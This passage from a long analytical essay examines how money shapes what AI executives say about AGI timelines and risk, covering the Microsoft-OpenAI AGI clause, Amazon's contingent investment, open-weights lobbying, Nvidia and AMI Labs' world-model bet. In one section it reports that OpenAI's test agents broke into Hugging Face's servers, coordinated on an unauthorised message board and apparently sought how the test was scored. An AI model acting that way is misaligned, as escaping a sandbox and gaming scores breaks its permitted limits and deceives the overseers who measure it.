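The Information reported in May that the payments were capped at $38 billion. At 20% of revenue, OpenAI would reach the cap after earning $190 billion. If the cap covers the five years from 2026 to 2030, revenue would have to average $38 billion a year to reach it, almost twice the rate at the end of 2025. If revenue stayed at that 2025 rate, the payments would total only $20 billion.

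The exchange is weak evidence of what each company expected. Under the October terms, the revenue share would end only when the panel verified AGI. If the panel would have done so in 2028, the guarantee through 2030 gained Microsoft two years of payments. If it would not have done so until 2040, Microsoft gave up ten years of payments. A Microsoft board that was certain AGI was decades away should have asked for a good deal in return for accepting 2030. It may have got one, since Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI and the two companies were negotiating cloud exclusivity at the same time. Accepting the date is therefore compatible with a wide range of private forecasts, but it fits a short or uncertain timeline slightly better than a very long one.

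After April, Microsoft no longer benefited through the announced payments when people said AGI had not yet arrived. It still had other reasons to care what people believed about AGI, including its shares in OpenAI and its software business. Comparing how its executives talked about AGI before and after the clause was removed could help show whether the clause had influenced them.

### Amazon's $35 billion

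A second contract that might depend on AGI came to light two months before the Microsoft clause ended. Amazon was negotiating to invest up to $50 billion in OpenAI, and The Information reported that $35 billion of it would depend on either an AGI milestone or an OpenAI initial public offering (IPO). Reuters said on 25 February that it could not immediately verify the report (Sharma, *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI*). Two days later, OpenAI (2026) announced the deal and said only that the $35 billion would follow in the coming months "when certain conditions are met".

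Amazon's filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, give more detail. GeekWire reviewed them on the day of the announcement. Amazon could buy its remaining shares at any time, and would have to buy them if OpenAI held an IPO or if a "Mandatory Funding Event" occurred. In the second case, it would have five business days to buy every remaining share. Amazon redacted the definition of that event. The obligation would lapse at the end of 2028, or sooner if the companies ended a separate, unpublished collaboration agreement.

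The Verge and others speculated that the hidden event was AGI. Altman seemed to deny it on CNBC, saying, "We're not doing new deals that stop when AGI gets reached." GeekWire took this as a sign that the Amazon deal had no AGI clause. But Altman ruled out only deals that end at AGI. A deal that obliged Amazon to pay $35 billion at AGI would continue, so his statement could be true even if The Information's report was right. The report could also have been right when it was published and wrong two days later, because the parties were still negotiating. Either is possible because the event is redacted.

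If the event was AGI, declaring it would have brought OpenAI $35 billion in funding, whereas Microsoft had gained under its own contract as long as AGI had not been declared. Amazon would have had little interest in delay. The filing gives its commitment as $34,999,999,447.98, because the share price did not divide evenly into $35 billion, which suggests that the companies had already fixed the price. If AGI made OpenAI more valuable, Amazon would want the shares at that price anyway. The obligation would hurt Amazon only if the shares were worth less than the agreed price when the event happened.

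Even a completed purchase would not show that anyone thought AGI had arrived, since Amazon could buy voluntarily and an IPO could also force the purchase.

### What Nadella and Altman said while the clause was in force

Nadella made his best-known remark about AGI in February 2025, when OpenAI could still declare AGI without an outside panel. In the interview *Satya Nadella*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him what Microsoft would do if its AI revenue grew tenfold to $130 billion a year. Nadella replied that the first thing to look for was economic growth. If AI was like the Industrial Revolution, it should bring similar growth, which he put at 10%, or about 5% after inflation in developed countries. He went on: "Us self-claiming some AGI milestone, that's just nonsensical benchmark hacking to me."

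This suited Microsoft, because only an AGI announcement by OpenAI could end Microsoft's rights, and Nadella was telling a large audience that such announcements were worthless. His alternative standard, 10% growth in the world economy, was also far more demanding than the contract, which reportedly required systems that could earn about $100 billion in total profits. Patel pointed out that 10% growth would mean about $10 trillion of extra output every year. OpenAI could have met the contract's standard while the world economy was still far from growing that fast.

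Nadella might have had reasons other than the clause for saying it. Microsoft sells software and computing to businesses, which pay for results, and he told Patel that a company can "go off the rails" by getting excited about supply without understanding what customers value. Many economists would also rather look at output than at a company's own announcement. Nadella's "us" included Microsoft and the rest of the industry, so he was not criticising only his partner.

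Nadella also did not predict in the interview that AGI is far off. According to Patel's episode summary, Nadella "doesn't believe in AGI", but that goes beyond what he said. When Patel asked whether there would ever be something that automates all cognitive labour, Nadella objected to the definition. He said that today's knowledge work could probably be automated, but that people would then find new work to do. Asked whether AI would eventually do the new work as well, he answered, "It may", and added that there would then be a third kind of work. Someone could hold this view and still expect AI to do every office job that exists today within three years.

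Nadella's investment decisions were consistent with his caution. Patel asked why Microsoft was not spending $800 billion instead of $80 billion if it expected such growth. Nadella said that supply and demand had to match at some point, that the industry would overbuild, and that he looked forward to leasing capacity in 2027 and 2028, when prices would have fallen. If he had privately expected AGI within two years, holding back would have been an expensive way to appear skeptical. But a chief executive can also hold back because shareholders dislike risk, so these decisions are only moderate evidence that he was sincere.

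Altman had the opposite interest, but his public statements often did not reflect it. In November 2023 he told the Financial Times that OpenAI still had far to go before AGI and would need much more computing power first, and that he hoped Microsoft would invest more. Saying so helped him seek that investment, because an investor whose rights would expire at AGI would want to hear that AGI was some way off. In August 2025, according to The Decoder, he called AGI "not a super useful term". He was playing down a term that OpenAI could have used to end some of Microsoft's rights, by insisting that it was meaningful and that the company had reached AGI.

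Altman had concerns besides the clause. In mid-2025 he needed Microsoft's support for OpenAI's restructuring, and hastily declaring AGI would have endangered the negotiations and invited a lawsuit. He may also have thought the term unhelpful, as many researchers do. Altman and Nadella had opposite stakes in the clause, yet both played down the word "AGI" in 2025. Since Altman did so without Nadella's stake, the clause is not needed to explain why Nadella did.

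The clause could still have influenced Nadella. He knew about it, had worried about depending on OpenAI, and had a great deal of money at risk, so readers have good reason to give less weight to his opinion on whether an announcement of AGI should count. Showing that the clause changed his mind would require other evidence, such as a private forecast that differed from his public one, or an estimate he revised after learning the terms. GeekWire's report on his testimony contains no private estimate of when AGI would arrive.

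## Open-weights companies and low estimates of risk

Nobody can take published model weights back, so a government that expected AI to become dangerous soon might forbid companies to publish them. This could help explain why some people at Meta, which has published its models' weights, said that the risk from AI was low. The most prominent of them was Yann LeCun, who in turn accuses the companies that warn of danger of wanting laws that would shut out their competitors.

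### Why a company gives its models away

Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing them did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also complained that Apple restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone, and wrote that he did not want Meta to depend on a competitor in the same way for AI.

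Paris, Guo and Moon list further motives for releasing open models in *One of Silicon Valley's Most Divisive Topics*. A free model can improve a company's reputation and become an industry standard. Outside developers help improve it, and the company can later hire people who already know how it works. But developers can become dependent on one company's models and tools, so openness may spread power less widely than its advocates claim.

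Free models also push down the price of what rivals sell. Suppose a closed lab charges $10 for an amount of text that costs $2 of computing to produce. If another company publishes an equally good model, any cloud provider can offer it for, say, $2.50, and the closed lab must cut its price or lose customers. A publisher that earns its money from advertising loses little. A chipmaker may gain, because $1 million of customer spending paid for $200,000 of computing at the old price and pays for $800,000 at the new one. The real gain would be smaller, because closed labs spend much of their income on chips to train their next models.

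Meta limited how much its largest rivals could benefit. Under the Llama 2 licence of July 2023, any company whose products already had more than 700 million monthly users had to ask Meta for permission to use the model.

French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that LeCun described Meta's debate over Llama 2 to the journalist Steven Levy at the VivaTech conference in Paris in 2026. LeCun said that Meta's leaders discussed every week whether to release the model openly, and that he and the chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, argued vehemently for it. Zuckerberg finally said, "Yeah, we're going to open source Llama 2. Tell me how." The repeated debates suggest that the business case for release was not obvious inside Meta. However, LeCun was on the winning side, and his account leaves out whether his opponents feared lawsuits, misuse or the loss of a commercial advantage.

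### Four steps from open weights to low risk

The argument that a company like Meta gains from low estimates of risk has four steps:

1. Nobody can recall weights once a company has published them.
2. Lawmakers will probably restrict a release that nobody can reverse if dangerous capabilities look close.
3. The company profits from publishing weights.
4. The company therefore gains if danger looks distant.

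In 2023, Meta's first Llama model leaked onto the message board 4chan within days of its release, according to Scientific American's *An Alliance Calling For More Open AI Should Heed Their Own Call*. Paris and colleagues note that a company cannot monitor how people use a model they have downloaded, and that users can bypass its safeguards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the same point to a US Senate subcommittee that July, but added that the open models then available posed relatively limited risks, as NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) recounts. Whether an irreversible release does harm depends on what the model can do.

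The EU's AI Act requires less documentation from developers who release general-purpose models openly, unless the model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model whose training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. An open-weights developer in Europe therefore benefits directly if regulators judge its model to be less risky.

California's SB 1047 gives more mixed support. The bill, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans and be able to shut their models down. It would also have let the state attorney general sue developers over catastrophic harm. Developers can't shut down copies of their models on other people's computers, so legislators limited the shutdown requirement to copies the developer controlled. Meta still opposed the bill, arguing that liability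 for what other people did with its models would discourage open release. LeCun said the bill rested on an illusion of existential risk.

Other companies' positions did not follow the divide between open and closed models. OpenAI, which sold access to closed models, opposed the bill and preferred federal rules. Elon Musk's xAI had published the weights of its Grok-1 model that March, but Musk supported the bill. Anthropic, whose models are closed, concluded after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. An interest in open weights can explain Meta's complaint about modified copies, but the bill's other requirements would have applied to any company training very large models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September on the grounds that it covered only the most expensive models, although smaller ones might prove just as dangerous, an objection that did not depend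 on danger being far off.

A Chinese model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, started the next large dispute. Unveiled on 16 July 2026, it came close to the performance of the best American models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). The US government had embraced open models in its AI Action Plan a year earlier but was now considering restrictions on Chinese ones, according to Geo News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang makes X debut with urgent open-source AI plea* (2026). White House adviser Michael Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had cloned an American model. Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he doesn't want open AI models banned* adds that a Senate proposal had raised fears that the government might shut down open models it considered a risk to public safety or the economy.

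Officials reacted to a more capable open model, as the second step predicts. But they were also worried about Chinese competition and copying, and a reassuring forecast about AGI would not have addressed those worries.

On 24 July, 25 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026), a letter opposing restrictions on open weights. According to *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026), the signatories accepted that open weights carry distinct risks but considered prohibition the wrong response. They argued that closed models create single points of failure and that outside researchers can find flaws in open ones. *Microsoft, Nvidia, Other US Tech Giants Champion Open Weight AI Models* (NDTV Profit, 2026) quotes their claim that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safer".

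This weakens the fourth step. An open-weights company can gain if people think danger is distant, but it can also gain if they think danger is close and openness is the best defence. Some recent evidence supported the second view. That month, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. According to The Indian Express' *Why Anthropic backs open-weight AI models*, Hugging Face's staff tried to use a commercial model to respond to the attack, but its safety guardrails blocked them, so they switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. In reply to the broader argument, Amodei said that defence may be much harder in biology, where a capable model might quickly help someone turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing protection could take years.

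Paris and colleagues found little solid evidence on either side of the debate over open weights. Researchers have not yet shown some of the feared misuse, and some of the claimed benefits are based on experience with ordinary open-source software, which may not carry over to AI models. For example, few independent auditors can afford to examine a very large model even when they have its weights.

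The third step, that the company profits from publishing, needs checking for each company and year. Meta could cover the cost of giving Llama away with its advertising business, whereas Mistral, a French company that publishes many of its models' weights, has to make its money from AI.

### A low risk and a late date

Even if all four steps held, they would give the company a reason to say that AI is safe. They would not give it much reason to say that AGI is far away. A lawmaker who is deciding whether to restrict open weights might estimate the chance of serious harm as

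chance of harm within five years = chance of AGI within five years × chance of serious harm if AGI arrives.

If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it arrives, a 4% chance of causing serious harm, the overall chance of serious harm from AGI is 2%, leaving out harm from less capable systems. The overall chance is also 2% if AGI has a 4% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of causing serious harm if it does. A company that wants to avoid restrictions gains equally from either pair of beliefs, and it can also gain by claiming that a closed model would be no safer.

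Several people with an interest in open weights have forecast AGI or made it their goal. In January 2024, Zuckerberg announced that AGI would become one of Meta's central aims, as OODA Loop's *Meta's AI Chief Yann LeCun on AGI, Open-Source, and AI Risk* (2024) notes. He said then that Meta meant to open-source it responsibly. In July 2024, Liang Wenfeng, founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that his company was aiming at AGI and would not move to closed models. He thought AGI might take two, five or ten years but would arrive within his lifetime.

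LeCun worked at Meta with Zuckerberg and had argued harder than most for releasing Llama 2. But in a February 2024 interview with TIME, he said that LLMs are "not a road towards what people call 'AGI'". This did not help Meta attract researchers and users to Llama, which is an LLM. If he had wanted only to protect open weights, he could have said, as Zuckerberg did, that Meta would build AGI and share it responsibly. Meta's interest in publishing weights is therefore a reason to discount what LeCun said then about danger, but hardly a reason to discount what he said about LLMs. His later stake in AMI Labs is a separate interest and has to be considered separately.

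Open-weights companies have a mild interest in saying that AGI is far away, because it makes one part of their case easier. A company that expects AGI in three years has to explain why it would be safe to let anyone download it. Predicting AGI in 30 years lets the company postpone that question. Zuckerberg and Liang gave up this advantage, perhaps because a company that plans to build AGI finds it easier to recruit researchers.

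### Meta's move away from full openness

On 30 July 2025, Zuckerberg published a letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, saying that superintelligence was now in sight. He wrote that it would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. A year earlier he had called open source the safer path.

LeCun described the change at VivaTech. In 2025, Zuckerberg created TBD Lab to connect FAIR, Meta's fundamental research team, with the Llama developers. FAIR then had to spend more of its effort on short-term goals. LeCun said he left because of this shift and talk of restricting what researchers could publish. He insisted that he was still on good terms with Zuckerberg and Bosworth.

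Meta released Muse Spark, the successor to Llama 4, in April 2026. French Tech Journal reported from VivaTech that Meta had "clammed up" and that Chinese labs were leading in open models. Meta signed a letter against restricting open weights in July and released Muse Glimmer with open weights in August. At the same time, Zuckerberg urged Washington to lower barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times.

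A sincere fear of misuse would explain why Meta became more cautious as its models improved, but so would commercial interest. Meta was spending far more on AI than when it released Llama 2, and competitors could study and build on whatever it published. Zuckerberg's letter alone isn't enough to tell which reason mattered more.

His statements about timing did not become more or less skeptical as Meta's policy on weights changed. He made AGI a goal while Meta was publishing its best models, and he announced that superintelligence was in sight as Meta became more selective about what it published. A few months after Muse Glimmer, Alexandr Wang claimed that superintelligence "is arriving". If an interest in open weights had pushed Meta's leaders towards late forecasts, they should have sounded most skeptical in 2023 and 2024.

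### Nvidia and Hugging Face

Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train and run AI, organised the July 2026 letter. Its co-founder Jensen Huang, then chief executive, devoted his first post on X to the letter and wrote that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models". That position suited Nvidia, which sells chips to companies that run either kind and has invested in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Wider use of free models gives Nvidia customers beyond the few labs that train the largest systems.

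Nvidia also stands to lose if lawmakers become alarmed about AI, whatever they decide about open weights. In late November, Amodei publicly supported three bills that would tighten export restrictions on technology such as Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times' *Beyond our control*. Nvidia benefits most if people believe that AI will soon be enormously useful and is safe to sell everywhere. That gives Huang an interest in low estimates of risk and, if anything, in early dates for AGI. In March 2024, Reuters reported him saying that AGI could arrive within five years if it meant passing human tests.

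In early September 2026, six weeks after the letter, Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, which had also signed it. The $12.93 billion price includes roughly $11.9 billion for Hugging Face's investors and up to about $1 billion in equity to retain staff, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Edges Down On DOJ Interest*. Nvidia said in its announcement that more than 18 million people and 200,000 companies used the platform and had shared at least 3 million models there, according to UA.News' *US DOJ reviews Nvidia's $12.9bn Hugging Face deal*. The platform would lose some of its value if governments banned the release of capable open weights. Nvidia had not yet announced the purchase in July, so readers of the letter could not have counted it among the company's interests then.

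The deal is also a reason to examine the letter's claim that open weights prevent a few companies from capturing the gains from AI. NDTV's *US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say* reports that US Justice Department officials have asked whether the deal would let Nvidia control a fundamental distribution point for AI. Huang has promised that the platform will stay open to other companies' models and chips. Nvidia expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, so nobody can yet judge whether it will keep that promise. Huang resigned as chief executive and left the board in November, according to *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang Resigns After 33 Years, As Interim CEO Steps In* (Lilly, 2026). He may still have a financial interest in the company, since founders usually keep shares.

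### The charge that warnings lead to regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when leading firms shape rules to burden their competitors. In October 2023, LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of attempting it through fear-mongering and "massive corporate lobbying" (Love, 2023, *Meta's chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good*). He thought that if they succeeded, a few companies would control AI and therefore what people read and learn. Hassabis told CNBC that he disagreed with most of this.

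The mechanism is plausible. If the law requires a safety test that costs $5 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.025% of it, but a startup with $10 million spends half. The effect depends on how the law is written, though, and a threshold like SB 1047's $100 million in training costs would exempt the startup. Large open-weights companies also lobby. Less than two months after LeCun's accusation, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance with more than 50 other founding members to promote open AI. According to the article in Scientific American, EU lawmakers were considering an exemption for certain open-source models at the time.

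LeCun has given different explanations for Amodei's warnings. In June 2025, according to The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split*, he wrote that someone who warned of doom while working on AGI must be dishonest or corrupt, or else have a "huge superiority complex". On 1 October 2026, Fortune published an interview in which he called Amodei "completely deluded" and "crazy". Perfil's *Yann LeCun, un padrino que no tiene miedo* notes that LeCun also called Amodei honest. By 22 November he was writing on X that since GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, Amodei had always hyped the dangers to get open models outlawed and stay in control.

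These explanations conflict, because a man who is honest but deluded about the danger is not exaggerating it to get his competitors banned, even if his company benefits from his delusion.

In the Fortune interview, LeCun said that regulatory capture worried him more than extinction, according to *Yann LeCun contro il CEO di Anthropic Dario Amodei* (De Agostini, 2026). He also called the claim that AI could kill everyone the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Both complaints could be right if the warnings put off the public and win over legislators. But a company harms itself when it frightens its own customers, so people who make the capture argument have to show that any help from legislators outweighs that harm.

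LeCun had "zero concerns" about recent incidents with AI agents, including the attack on Hugging Face. Constantin quotes him saying that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and had escaped because OpenAI's test environments were leaky. METR, which investigated the attack, found in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that the attack seemed aimed mainly at working out how the test was scored. OpenAI had asked for high scores but not for a break-in, so the incident also shows how software can pursue a goal in ways its developers did not intend.

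Better containment might have prevented the attack, as LeCun said, but that leaves open whether governments should regulate. Perfil notes that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management and concluded that companies should be accountable for such failures.

LeCun argues for free access partly by comparing LLMs to the printing press. At VivaTech he said LLMs spread knowledge rather than generate it, and compared people who would restrict them to the Ottoman authorities who resisted printing. NDTV notes that the history is more complicated, since printers in Aleppo were producing Arabic books in 1706. Claude's part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a larger problem for the comparison, since a system that can help produce a new proof does more than spread existing knowledge.

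### Replies to the capture charge

In July 2026, people were accusing Anthropic, the only frontier lab that had not signed the industry letter, of wanting to ban open models to protect its business. Amodei (2026) responded in *Our position on open-weights models* that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. He mainly feared that authoritarian governments would build more powerful AI than the US, and he considered it irrelevant whether they published the weights. Opposing a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open models went against Anthropic's immediate commercial interest, because the ban would have removed cheap competitors to Claude.

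Critics replied that his other proposals could do similar damage without a formal ban. Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, argued that Anthropic wanted to forbid whatever made open-weights models good, and noted that the company had never released one. The American Conservative's *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep* objected to mandatory safety testing and to a crackdown on distillation, in which developers train a model on a more capable model's outputs. Anthropic had accused the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude on a large scale.

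Amodei's proposals affect Anthropic in different ways. Mint covered those he made in July, and The Business Times covered those he added on 30 November.

| Proposal | Effect on Anthropic | Effect on open-weights developers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety tests for all sufficiently capable models | Must test its own models | Must find serious flaws before release, because they cannot withdraw the model afterwards |
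| Action against industrial-scale distillation | Protects Claude from copying | Lose a cheap way to improve their models |
| Tighter controls on chip exports | Holds back Chinese competitors | Chinese developers lose computing power |
| Government power to halt development of dangerous models | Could stop its own most advanced work | Could stop theirs, but only before they publish |
| A wait of 60 to 90 days before developers use their newest models to train successors | Slows its own research | Less effect on those behind the frontier |

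The capture argument is strongest for controls on distillation and chips, which would help Anthropic against its competitors and do it little harm. It is weakest for the waiting period and the power to halt development, which would burden frontier companies most. Amodei also delayed the first stage of training a new Anthropic model by at least six weeks, though outsiders cannot easily tell how much the delay hurt the company.

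OpenAI and Google signed a letter defending free competitors, although LeCun's 2023 accusation suggests that their leaders wanted to outlaw such competitors. Both companies signed within days, which left Anthropic alone in defending a closed business model that all three still depended on, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). But Masnick thinks they signed because news coverage had turned to their absence, so their signatures are only modest evidence of what they wanted.

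Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun, have both warned that AI could cause a catastrophe. Neither runs a frontier lab that would benefit from burdensome rules, so a theory about companies protecting their market share does not explain their views, though they could still be mistaken.

The people who make the capture charge have interests as well. Business Today's *Dario is wrong, knows absolutely nothing* reports Huang's claim that Amodei thinks AI is "so scary that only they should do it". At the time, Huang's company was selling the chips that Amodei wanted to restrict. Amodei had called an earlier version of the accusation an "outrageous lie", according to Lichtenberg (2025), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*. LeCun told Axios in May 2026 that people should not listen to chief executives because they have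 a vested interest in their products' power (Capacity, *Don't listen to CEOs*, 2026). His own company competes with theirs. On jobs, at least, he included himself, telling people to listen to economists instead of Amodei, Altman, Hinton, Bengio "or me".

Mandatory testing would probably burden open-weights developers more than closed ones, even if nobody had designed it to. A closed developer that discovers a dangerous flaw after release can change the model or cut off access, but an open-weights developer cannot recall published weights, so it has to find such flaws before release. Legislators would face this problem even without any influence from Anthropic.

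## Startups and researchers who back an alternative to language models

A startup that wants to build AI without relying on LLMs has to explain why anyone should fund it when the LLM companies have better products and far more money. Its founders usually answer that LLMs will never reach human-level intelligence. If they are right, the LLM companies' lead is worth less than it looks, and investors can buy a cheap stake in a company already working on the right method before its price rises.

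LeCun said at Sciences Po, a university in Paris, on 16 September 2026 that LLMs were very limited and could not lead to human-like intelligence. He then presented his own method as a better route, according to Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, “les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine”* (2026). An investor could accept his criticism of LLMs and still reject his alternative, because AMI Labs would fail if world models also fell short.

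### How AMI Labs' method works

An LLM chooses each token, a word or part of a word, from a list of perhaps 100,000, so it can give every candidate a probability. This is much harder with video. A small frame of 256 by 256 pixels, with 256 levels for each of three colours, can take 256^196,608 forms, a number with more than 470,000 digits. In *Learning Abstractions*, a published conversation with Manyika, LeCun says that nobody can compute useful probabilities over so many possible frames, and that much of the detail is unpredictable anyway. A video of a tree, for example, does not contain enough information to predict how each leaf will move.

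His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). An encoder turns each piece of video into a list of numbers, called a representation. A predictor then uses the present representation to guess the next one. If *x* is the present, *y* is what happens next, *E* is the encoder and *P* is the predictor, training tries to make this error small:

error = ‖P(E(x)) − E(y)‖²

The system never has to generate the next frame, so the encoder can leave out details such as a tree's leaves and keep the trunk. LeCun compares this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without tracking any of its molecules.

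An encoder could make the error zero without learning anything by giving every video the same list of numbers. LeCun calls this "collapse" and says that preventing it is the difficulty. One remedy is to add a penalty when the representations of different videos are too alike.

To plan, the system must also predict the effects of its own actions, so the predictor takes an action as a second input. A robot could then predict the results of a thousand ways of moving its arm and choose the one that ends closest to its goal. LeCun says that a pure LLM produces one token after another without comparing complete plans.

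For AMI Labs to reach human-level intelligence this way and reward its investors, several things must be true:

- The encoder must keep the details that matter. If it discards a hairline crack in a pipe as noise, the system will plan as though the pipe were sound.
- Researchers must be able to prevent collapse in very large systems that learn from many kinds of data.
- What a system learns from video must help it with law, mathematics and other subjects that people mostly learn through language.
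- AMI Labs must profit from the method before larger companies copy it. The company promises open publications and open-source code, which would make copying easier.

None of these conditions is about LLMs. World models could succeed and LLMs could still reach human-level intelligence first.

LeCun's argument about video is also narrower than his conclusion. He accepts that predicting tokens works for text. To get from there to the claim that LLMs cannot reach human-level intelligence, he needs the further premise that such intelligence requires an understanding of the physical world that text does not provide. In support of it he compares a child with a chatbot, as he did at a Paris conference that Dina covered in July 2026. In its usual form, the comparison says that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives roughly 2 megabytes a second through the eyes:

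16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 trillion bytes

That is about as much data as all the text used to train a large LLM. But what a child sees is nearly identical from one moment to the next, so the child receives much less new information than the total suggests. People blind from birth also become fully intelligent, although they learn about the physical world through touch and movement, which text does not provide either. The comparison gives a reason to study video, but it doesn't show that text is insufficient. It also matters less under a definition like the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers only non-physical work.

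The early technical results are mixed. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes preprints that LeCun's circle published in late May as supporting the kind of representation JEPA aims for, while showing that current models remain brittle. Because these researchers want the method to work, a reader might wait for other laboratories to replicate the supporting results. The brittleness is easier to believe because they had little reason to exaggerate it.

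### Companies with rival methods

Several well-known researchers have founded companies on the view that the industry's main method is missing something.

| Company | Founder | Method | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | Yann LeCun | World models that predict abstract representations | Raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, at a value of $3.5 billion before the new money |
| World Labs | Fei-Fei Li, who created the image dataset ImageNet | World models that generate 3D scenes | Raised $1.23 billion; AMD bought it in November 2026 for about $8 billion in shares |
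| Safe Superintelligence | Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI | Largely undisclosed; he wants models that learn as efficiently as people | Raised about $3 billion by late 2025; valued at $32 billion that April |
| Ineffable Intelligence | David Silver, who led Google DeepMind's Go-playing program AlphaGo | Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error | Press reports in early 2026 had it raising about $1 billion at a value of about $4 billion |
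| Ndea | François Chollet and Mike Knoop | Program synthesis, which searches for a short program that solves a problem, with deep learning to guide the search | Undisclosed |

These founders disagree about what language models lack. World Labs uses a generative model to build a whole scene from a picture or a description, according to VentureBeat. AMI Labs says on its website that generative approaches "do not work well" for much of the data that sensors collect. If LeCun's reasons for this view are right, they weaken the case for part of World Labs' plan as well as for LLMs. An investor who accepts that LLMs are insufficient still has to choose among alternative methods, most of which will probably fail.

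AMI Labs first sought €500 million, according to Fortune (2025), and raised almost twice that. Its investors include Nvidia, Samsung and Jeff Bezos' investment office, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Sacra's *AMI Labs* adds Toyota Ventures, the Singaporean state investor Temasek and the venture arm of Bpifrance, the French public investment bank. The company then had about a dozen employees, according to The Decoder's *Investors bet $1 billion on Yann LeCun's vision for AI beyond LLMs*. Hawley (2026) notes in *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs Raises $1.03 Billion to Build Machines* that it had no product or revenue and did not expect either soon.

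AMI Labs' plans remain general. The company lists industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare as uses for its models. Its first partner is Nabla, a digital health company founded by AMI Labs' chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, who is now Nabla's chairman. Nabla's interest is therefore weak evidence that outside customers want world models. According to Okaz's *مليارات.. تطارد «الذكاء المكاني»*, which cites TechCrunch, co-founder Michael Rabbat said in September 2026 that AMI Labs was still researching and building, and gave no product plans or dates.

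TechCrunch's *Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raises $1.03 billion to build world models* quotes LeBrun's prediction that "in six months, every company will call itself a world model to raise funding." He was distinguishing AMI Labs from imitators, but his warning could apply to every company in the table.

### The investor's sum

A round of this size can look like a verdict on LLMs. Hawley calls AMI Labs' round a major vote of confidence. But an investor can buy shares in a company that will probably fail, as long as success would be valuable enough. Ignoring everything else, a 3.5% chance of owning a company worth $100 billion is worth

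0.035 × $100 billion = $3.5 billion,

which is the value that investors put on AMI Labs before adding their money. The new investors actually needed a slightly better chance. They paid $1.03 billion for about 23% of a company that was then worth $4.53 billion, so they needed a 4.5% chance to break even.

An investor could reach that figure while expecting LLMs to win. Suppose she gives LLMs a 90% chance of reaching human-level intelligence first, and gives AMI Labs an even chance of becoming a $100 billion company if they don't. Her investment then has a 10% × 50% = 5% chance of succeeding.

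Time and dilution raise the bar considerably. Investors want a return for every year they wait, and each later funding round shrinks their share. The table assumes a 15% annual return for eight years and later rounds that reduce the investor's share by 30%.

| Assumptions | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| $100 billion outcome, $3.5 billion price | 3.5% |
| $100 billion outcome, $4.53 billion price | 4.5% |
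| The same, with time and dilution | About 20% |
| $400 billion outcome, with time and dilution | About 5% |

With these costs included, the investor in the example would refuse the deal if she hoped for $100 billion at most. She would roughly break even at $400 billion, which is less than OpenAI's value of about $500 billion in October 2025, as implied by Microsoft's stake. Outcomes that large are rare, but investors in this field have recent examples.

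Backers of alternatives to language models can also make money without any breakthrough. The Indian Express' *Why AMD is buying World Labs* says World Labs raised its first $230 million at a valuation of $1 billion. ABC Money's *AMD Closes $8.2bn World Labs Deal, Hires Fei-Fei Li* (2026) reports that the company was discussing a valuation of about $5 billion in January 2026, ten months before AMD completed the purchase at roughly $8.2 billion. World Labs' first product, Marble, makes 3D scenes. The early investors multiplied their money several times without anyone having to show that world models lead to human-level intelligence, or that LLMs do not.

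Many investors back both language-model companies and companies developing alternatives. Nvidia has invested in AMI Labs as well as in Anthropic and OpenAI. Amazon, while committing up to $50 billion to OpenAI, joined the investment arms of Nvidia and AMD in a €267 million round for Odyssey ML, another company that simulates the physical world, according to The Irish Times' *Amazon backs AI start-up developing models to simulate physical world* (2026). Nvidia and AMD can also profit from selling chips to the startups. These investments suggest that the investors think world models might matter, which is compatible with any view of LLMs except certainty that LLMs will make every other method worthless.

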